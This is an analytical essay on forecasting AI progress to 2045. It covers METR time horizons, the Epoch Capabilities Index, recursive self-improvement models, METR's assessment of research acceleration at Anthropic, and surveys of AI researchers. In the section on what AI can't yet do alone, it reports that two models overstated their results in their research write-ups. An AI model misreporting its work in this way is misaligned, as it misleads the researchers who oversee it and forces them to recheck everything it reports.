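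The last row uses the 80% horizon that METR's chart shows for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR argues that trends at higher success rates should be similar to the 50% trend, because the 80% trend has been so far. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* were less sure. One noted that the 80% horizon had grown quickly for a while, then returned to about its earlier pace after OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025.

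A one-year horizon is hard to interpret. METR compares the workers it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could, about half the time, finish a self-contained, clearly specified programming project that would take such a person a year alone. Few such projects exist. METR notes that most work lasting months requires collaboration, which none of its tasks include, and that reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

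Some forecasters think no finite horizon equals full human ability. If a model were as good as people at work of every length, its success rate wouldn't fall as tasks got longer, so it would never cross 50%. On this view, the horizon becomes infinite when AI reaches human level, so the trend line must bend upward before then.

Todd gives a more practical reason to expect this. A model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should need few new skills to work for several months. A commenter on his post replied that people don't develop like that, since a junior programmer who can build a feature in a few weeks still can't lead a project of a million lines of code. The commenter has a point about experience, but models may gain it differently, by training on thousands of projects at once.

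The argument for an infinite horizon is also weaker than it looks, because people also fail more often on longer projects, and METR sets a task's length using only successful attempts. If a model failed exactly as often as skilled people do, it would have a finite horizon on this scale. No one knows how long that horizon would be, because too few people have been tested on year-long tasks.

The scale stops being meaningful well before 2045. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours of work. From 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that length in mid-2030 at the faster rate and in spring 2033 at the slower one. No single person could finish a longer task, so there would be no human time to measure it by. A team could, but METR doesn't count work that splits easily into independent pieces as one long task. At the slower rate, the horizon at the end of 2045 would be more than 100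 million years of one person's work. The trend line is therefore useful for estimating what models might do in 2028 or 2030, but almost useless for the 2040s.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the evidence for a speed-up

To avoid depending on one set of programming tasks, forecasters can use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual results. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, Epoch AI can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

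Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and no score on it corresponds to human ability. A Russian news report on OpenAI's research data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives recent growth on Epoch AI's index as 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

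Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80% time horizon corresponds to a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both doubling times are close to METR's own recent figures, but the agreement is more a consistency check than independent evidence, because the conversion rate comes from METR's results. The conversion is also only approximate for any one model. Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR measured four hours.

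Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up. A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. It fitted the curve to the early results, measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

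It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML.

The first three gave strong evidence of a speed-up. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep.

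WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions. Its results also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers.

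Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate because several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the pair of straight lines. This uncertainty is the test's most important limitation for a long projection. The fits are nearly the same over six months but very different over ten years, when the pair of lines gives a single step up to a faster but steady pace and one of the accelerating curves goes to infinity.

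Newer data provide some evidence of further acceleration, at least at one company. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This finding does not establish whether AI's own research caused the speedup. It matters a good deal that the evidence includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no other change of pace.

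### Benchmark tasks and real work

The strongest recent challenge to these trends is *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November by the technology writer Ramez Naam. It uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own staff give them. Naam finds that the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The ECI scores of the companies' models imply much longer benchmark horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

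Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR's contractors start out knowing nothing about the project, and Naam reports that a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the unexplained gap is three- to fourfold, which is only seven or eight months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

A forecaster can correct for a fixed gap of any size by requiring a longer benchmark horizon before counting a job as automated. AI 2027 predicted a gap of this kind. Naam makes the more damaging claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, the forecast's slope would be wrong too.

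OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November post with the company's data, allows a rough check. It estimates how often agents completed tasks without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's formula to each month's pair of numbers, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a rate that would double it every 19 months. These estimates are crude because they use only two points a month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But the large contrast suggests that Naam is right about 80% success and would be mostly wrong about 50%.

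If both rates continued, agents at OpenAI would reach year-long tasks at 50% success in late 2030 and at 80% success in 2047. Both dates come from the same seven months of records on the same agents, but the higher reliability requirement moves the date past 2045.

Uneven ability could explain why the 80% horizon barely moved while the other grew. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write software for serving models to users. If a quarter of all requests are of a kind that agents nearly always fail, the overall success rate can't reach 80% even for very short tasks, however much the agents improve at everything else. The 80% horizon would then stay low until agents improved at their worst category, and might rise suddenly after that.

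OpenAI warns that the tasks its staff give agents may also change as the models get better. If researchers now hand over harder problems of the same length, the success rates understate progress. They could overstate it if staff have learned which requests to avoid. Benchmarks are better for measuring a trend in this respect because their tasks stay the same.

OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates, and its agents often need help. In an earlier version of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, an AI system classified whether agents had succeeded. Over half of the tasks it classified as successful in the 4–8 hour band had needed at least one human intervention. Counting assisted work would give a longer horizon, but unassisted work is the better measure for forecasting full automation.

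METR's own research supports much of what Naam says about the level of ability. METR's *Notes* summarize a March study of code that AI agents had written to fix real software problems. About half of the code that passed the automatic tests wasn't good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

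For the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

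METR has only just introduced these tests, so they show how well models perform now but not how quickly they are improving. Models could pass them in a year or in ten. The results make it hard to treat a week-long horizon as the ability to do a week of any researcher's work, because researchers need to come up with useful ideas for experiments.

### Measuring beyond the ceiling

Many forecasters most want to date the automation of AI research, which probably requires horizons of months or years. No one has measured a horizon that long, and longer horizons are harder to measure. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. METR's newest tasks are much longer than its old ones, but their lengths are estimates. As models improve, the top of the trend line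 therefore depends increasingly on estimates of how long people would take.

METR has tried a measure that doesn't need a pass mark, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human researcher get the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, including time lost to failed ideas.

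Six AI models tried to improve an entry that volunteers had already improved 78 times, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise, but Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5%. A measure like this could keep working for much stronger models because the budget can always be raised. It has few data points so far, and its figures for human costs come from two interviews and an AI model's estimates.

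OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in November, based on how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The score is the same kind of loss that Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving long-unsolved mathematics problems.

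This score won't saturate soon, but it leaves out everything developers add after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years of progress separate them. The score is also hard to translate into abilities. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear when it falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

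## AI speeding up its own development: models and evidence from inside companies

A trend line fitted to past results is reliable only while the process that produced those results stays the same. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind AI progress. AI now writes much of the code and helps run the experiments, so each improvement in AI also changes how soon the next one arrives.

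The full version of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor without human help. Progress would start to rise above the trend well before that, once AI saved researchers a noticeable amount of time. It may not keep accelerating, though, because easy ideas run out. Progress after 2027 depends a great deal on whether better AI speeds up research more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it down.

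### The feedback equation

Models of research usually start from this equation, which leaves out a constant that sets the units:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort. As before, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *R* stayed constant, growth in *A* would slow as *A* rose. Companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

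Now suppose that AI does the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

If λ ÷ β is above 1, the exponent is positive, so each improvement raises the growth rate and the loop accelerates. At exactly 1, growth is steady. Below 1, growth slows, though less than it would without AI researchers.

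In this example λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes seven months:

| β | λ ÷ β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.1 months | 2 months | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 7 months | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 8.3 months | 33 months | 14 years |

In the top row, the equation gives infinite efficiency after four and a half years, though something would obviously stop the process first. The second doublings differ by only about two months between rows, and measurements of efficiency are far too imprecise to detect that. An analyst with good data on the early years of the loop could therefore still be unable to tell which row matched reality.

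### Experiments need chips

AI researchers can't do much without computing power to test their ideas. If the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers, a 1% gain in efficiency might raise total research effort by only φ%, where φ is less than 1. The loop accelerates only if its strength, φ × λ ÷ β, is above 1. If λ ÷ β is 1.25, the loop would accelerate with φ at 1, but with φ at one half its strength is about 0.63 and it slows down.

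The limit is stricter if labor can't easily replace experiments. One common formula for that case, with both inputs equally important, is:

*R* = 2 × *L* × *E* ÷ (*L* + *E*)

*L* is research labor and *E* is computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. With the same computing power, ten times as much labor raises research effort 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labor would only double it.

How well research labor can replace experiments is one of the main disagreements about takeoff, the period when AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human ability. Good researchers get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments and catching bugs before a run wastes money. But small, cheap tests can miss most of the value of methods that help more at scale, such as the transformer.

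A company also has to train a new model before it benefits from most improvements in its methods, and this takes time. Lifland and colleagues added this delay to the AI Futures Model in August 2026. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecasts.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model turns the feedback equation into a forecast by simulating AI research at a leading company. Human programmers and AI agents supply coding labor. The model combines this labor with computing power to calculate how many experiments the company can run, then multiplies by research taste. The result is research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Higher efficiency increases effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is.

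In the first stage, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks as effective compute rises, following an S-shaped curve. The curve's upper limit is slightly above 100%, because with a limit of exactly 100%, people would always have some important tasks left to do. This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC).

To model the next stage, the automation of research taste, forecasters have to guess how much good judgment is worth and how quickly AI acquires it. Lifland's median estimate is that a top researcher's taste is worth four times a median researcher's. He also raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, because of early results from P-Zero Research. In those results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments, although only on tasks with checkable answers.

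In the takeoff stage, AI does both jobs better than people, and simulated progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, Brendan Halstead, one of its three forecasters, capped the length of takeoff in many of his simulations. He also gave a 25% chance that steps that must happen in sequence would make takeoff last at least six months.

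Everything after the first stage depends on when the AC arrives, and the model has three ways of estimating that:

- **Time horizon.** The forecaster picks the METR time horizon that an AC would have and asks when AI will reach it. Nobody knows the right length.
- **Revenue.** The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an AC would earn. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips the company sets aside for customers, so the link to coding ability is loose.
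- **Coding speed-up.** The forecaster estimates how much AI already speeds up programmers and how fast that figure is rising. Lifland and colleagues give this method the most weight, because they find it easier to say what speed-up an AC would provide.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because one person chose all the inputs and the methods share the same simulation of how fast AI improves. An error in that simulation would move all three dates together. The forecaster matters more than the method, since the three authors' August medians for the AC ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

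### Working out a date from the speed-up

A simplified version of the speed-up method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that an AC would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. He subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19:

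doublings needed = log₂ 19 = 4.25

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of the AC in May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months instead, the AC would arrive after 15 months, in November 2027.

| Speed-up now | Speed-up needed | Doubling time | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
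| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 months | 51 | November 2030 |

The 32 is the full model's median for the speed-up an AC would provide, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current speed-up. The result depends very little on the required speed-up, which is an advantage of the method. It depends much more on the doubling time, which has the weakest evidence.

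The evidence comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Taken literally, the gain above 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to three and a half months because the newest model in the period, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They acknowledge that staff probably exaggerate, but point out that a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the doubling time. This holds if staff inflate the gain by the same proportion each time, but not if they exaggerate more just after an exciting new model arrives, which is when the survey with the estimate of 4 took place.

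Another survey implies a slower rate. In May, METR (2026) asked people how much more valuable their work was because of AI. They answered 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. A gain that rises from 0.3 to 1 in a year doubles about every seven months, which would mean the AC arrives in January 2029. METR warns that people are bad at answering such questions, and value isn't the same as coding speed.

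### How large is the speed-up now?

METR has also tried to measure the speed-up directly, by randomly assigning software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the times. Its February update (METR, 2026) reported a speed-up of only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold. But a growing number of developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost those AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It calls the result very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up in 2026.

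Output figures suggest a much larger effect. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, according to *When AI builds itself*, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa asked what an eightfold increase implies if researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is a poor substitute for their other work, they would spend the time they save on other things, and code output could rise eightfold only if AI made coding at least 23 times faster. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly twice as long on coding and need only about four times as much code per hour. Either way, he argues, AI makes the researcher more than twice as productive overall.

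Some of his colleagues disagree with his argument, which depends on the new code being as useful as the old. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research doubts the high figures for another reason. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers whether Anthropic would value its AI as much as having staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely, and its rough guess is 1.55 times.

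Kokotajlo's 2 is therefore a reasonable middle figure, and an error in it would not change the forecast much. A bigger worry is that the method extrapolates 21 months from seven months of survey answers. It also stops at the AC and leaves out research taste and chip supply, so it can't be used to predict whether progress in 2029 would be explosive or merely fast.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

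The best evidence about the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29. According to extracts that Mowshowitz published, its evidence included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

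METR estimates that AI progress is twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

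METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to the news site Infobae, but calls that estimate very uncertain. It is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. However, other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

If compute didn't speed up, better methods have to explain the difference. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, the industry-wide rate, two years of progress is a 225-fold increase. To fit that into one year with compute still growing fivefold, Anthropic would have had to make its methods 45 times as efficient. This assumes, as the AI Futures Model does, that index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. A literal 45-fold gain is hard to believe, and some of the rise may come from training that helps especially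 with the kinds of task in the index. METR warns that the index favors tasks with easily checked answers, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

Staff reported far larger effects in informal polls. Those using the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Kokotajlo's calculation, a coding speed-up of 12 in October would leave less than one doubling to go and put the AC in February 2027. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little thought. The figures of 12 and 2 are still compatible, because in the formula for labor and experiments above, 12 times as much labor with the same chips gives 1.85 times as much research.

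Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative but left the main conclusions unchanged. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

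There are some reasons to trust METR's judgment anyway. The companies it evaluates give it access to their models but don't pay it, and Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR has also criticized Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic miscounted a missing survey answer as a "no" in an earlier report, and that the company's argument didn't account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

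METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. The finding also covers only the period to about October 2027.

Some readers have extended the result much further. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simple version of the arithmetic starts with Anthropic having just made two years' worth of progress in one year. If the pace keeps doubling, the next two years' worth takes six months, the two years' worth after that takes three months, and so on, for a total of one more year.

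This is the case in the top row of the feedback equation's table, with more extreme numbers. The investigation found that the pace had doubled once, which isn't enough to establish that it doubles with every further step.

### What AI can't yet do alone

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made advances by itself. Tests in which AI does research on its own have had similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

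Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This could matter more than the low scores, because a researcher who has to recheck everything an agent reports saves much less time. Halstead had already suggested that problems with AI's honesty and judgment about evidence, rather than with its technical skill, might delay the AC.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with less clearly defined goals. Agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper and had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer it. The paper's authors then judged the results. On the two papers tested, the agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

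These tests are evidence about the second stage of the AI Futures Model. They are consistent with AI having automated much of the coding but little of the work of deciding what to try, in which case people still limit the pace of AI development. They also make the P-Zero results seem less impressive, because matching experts on checkable tasks evidently doesn't carry over to open-ended ones.

But three research problems can't establish a trend, and the models in Epoch AI's test were older than the unreleased ones at Anthropic. Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was real. Evaluators will need unpublished discoveries to repeat the test in 2027 and 2028. Until they repeat it, the low scores from 2026 are good evidence that AI research isn't fully automated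 now, but only weak evidence about when it will be.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In the terms used above, where a loop needs a strength of 1, that would be a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A weak loop still helps. If companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, feedback of strength *s* multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by:

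1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Growth is 11% faster than it would be without feedback at a feedback strength of 0.1, 25% faster at 0.2, and twice as fast at 0.5. As the strength approaches 1, the speedup grows without limit, and steady growth is no longer possible.

METR's results are weaker evidence against such a low strength than they seem, because the formula describes the long run and METR measured a single year. Suppose that new AI tools double research effort all at once and then give no further boost. With λ and β both equal to 1 and efficiency normally tripling every year, efficiency would grow fivefold in the first year. But researchers would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which would slow growth. By the end of that year the growth rate would be only 20% above normal, and a year later it would be 6% above.

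A weak loop can therefore produce a temporary burst of progress that looks like a takeoff. A roughly threefold jump in research effort could produce a burst matching the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold speed-up. The central estimate would require a jump of more than 20-fold, which is much harder to explain. Naam could still be right that the loop won't sustain itself, but his numbers fit METR's only if the index exaggerates Anthropic's progress or if much of the speed-up is temporary. It should be possible to tell the two views apart by 2028. If Naam is right, growth will fall back unless each new generation of AI adds a further boost. If growth keeps rising while compute growth stays the same, the loop is much stronger than he thinks.

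METR's staff have also worked on the theory. In July, METR summarized *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham model how AI speeds up AI research and ask whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Such a model can show which quantities the answer depends on, including how far better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Nobody has measured these quantities well, so the model can't predict when that might happen.

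In Whitfill and Cunningham's extreme case, algorithms can't usefully get ahead of training compute, so even millions of AI researchers would make progress only as fast as computing power grew, which could be about 1.5-fold a year in the 2030s. If the effects of algorithms and compute instead multiply, the outcome depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. A strong enough feedback loop could take AI far beyond human ability on existing chips.

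The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, so when the loop starts matters as well as how strong it is. Using a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, published in February 2026, Kwa estimated that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032. By then, growth in computing power may already have slowed. If AI automated research in 2028, the compute available for its experiments would keep growing fast for perhaps two more years. If that happened in 2035 instead, most of the gains would have to come from software, and a loop slightly too weak to sustain itself would add only a few years' worth of progress before 2045.

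## Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasters can survey many AI researchers and let each weigh the evidence, instead of modelling AI progress. AI Impacts has run four such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly the same questions. Over those surveys, the year by which researchers see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2061 to 2042.

The direction in which forecasts have shifted is fairly clear, but the dates are much less reliable, because researchers give very different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

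### Who takes part

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach who published at certain leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2016 it wrote to 1,634 people from two conferences, and 352 (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. In 2022 it used the same two conferences and got 738 replies (17%). It then expanded the list to five conferences and a journal, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%). For the newest round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (10%). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

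A low response rate biases a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk had no special reason to open it. Respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey.

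AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and they expect HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Authors from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else, so the longer list of venues doesn't explain the earlier dates in 2023.

### From three numbers to one curve

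To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (or 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL). Each person's answers gave three points on a curve of probability over time.

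AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points. Finally, it averages the curves:

average chance by year *t* = (*p*₁(*t*) + *p*₂(*t*) + … + *p*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n*

Here *p*₁(*t*) is the chance by year *t* on the first person's curve, and *n* is the number of people. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the date a typical researcher would name.

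Averaging the years instead would be misleading. In 2023, some respondents gave enormous numbers, so the mean answer for when FAOL would be 50% likely was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years.

The fitting step is cruder than necessary, because a curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using more flexible curves that matched all three points hardly changed the average, which depends much more on how the curves are combined.

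### The dates in each round

| Survey | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | Wait until the HLMI 50% date | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | about 2060 | 37 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| December 2024 | – | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that fits the earlier period of little change. The 296 researchers surveyed gave a 50% date of 2060, although respondents recontacted from the 2016 survey had moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076.

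Portfolio gives only the 50% dates for December 2024, so the most recent survey round with a usable range is 2023. Adamczewski puts the 20% and 80% points of that year's curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2031 and 2110. Interpolating gives a 25% date of about 2033 and a 75% date in the 2090s, a range of roughly 60 years. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 20% and 80% points are 2051 and 2843, which would put the 25% date in the late 2050s and the 75% date centuries away.

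The headline results for 2016 and 2022 cover only the 10% and 50% points, which aren't enough to work out a 75% date. The gap between those two points shrank from 36 years in 2016 to 31 in 2022 and 20 in 2023, mostly because the whole curve moved closer to the present. Relative to how far away they thought HLMI was, researchers were no surer of the date in 2023 than in 2016, since the wait for a 50% chance had gone from five times the wait for a 10% chance to six times.

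Oddly, the distant dates also moved much more than the near ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved an average of one year earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL 48. Between 2016 and the later surveys, forecasts for 15 of 18 comparable tasks moved *later*. If researchers based their HLMI dates on what they expected AI to do along the way, the two kinds of forecast should move together. The HLMI date may therefore reflect the general mood about AI more than a detailed picture of how it will develop.

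AI Impacts also asked how soon after HLMI machines would become vastly better than people at every profession. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. If HLMI arrived in 2047, that would mean a 60% chance of such machines by 2077. Most researchers evidently don't expect the rapid takeoff that the AI Futures Project considers likely, though they don't rule it out.

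### Asking for a year or for a probability

Adamczewski's summary of the raw 2023 answers makes the effects of wording easy to see, because it comes before any curve fitting. These are the median answers:

| What AI Impacts asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
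| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would become 50% likely typically chose one 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years typically said 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After curve fitting, the 50% point is 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the wording, not from who answered. In every survey round for which it has reported the comparison, asking for probabilities gave later dates.

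The published date of 2047 combines answers to two versions of the question, because AI Impacts asked half its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. The date would have been about 2040 if AI Impacts had asked everyone for years, as many earlier surveys did, and about 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities.

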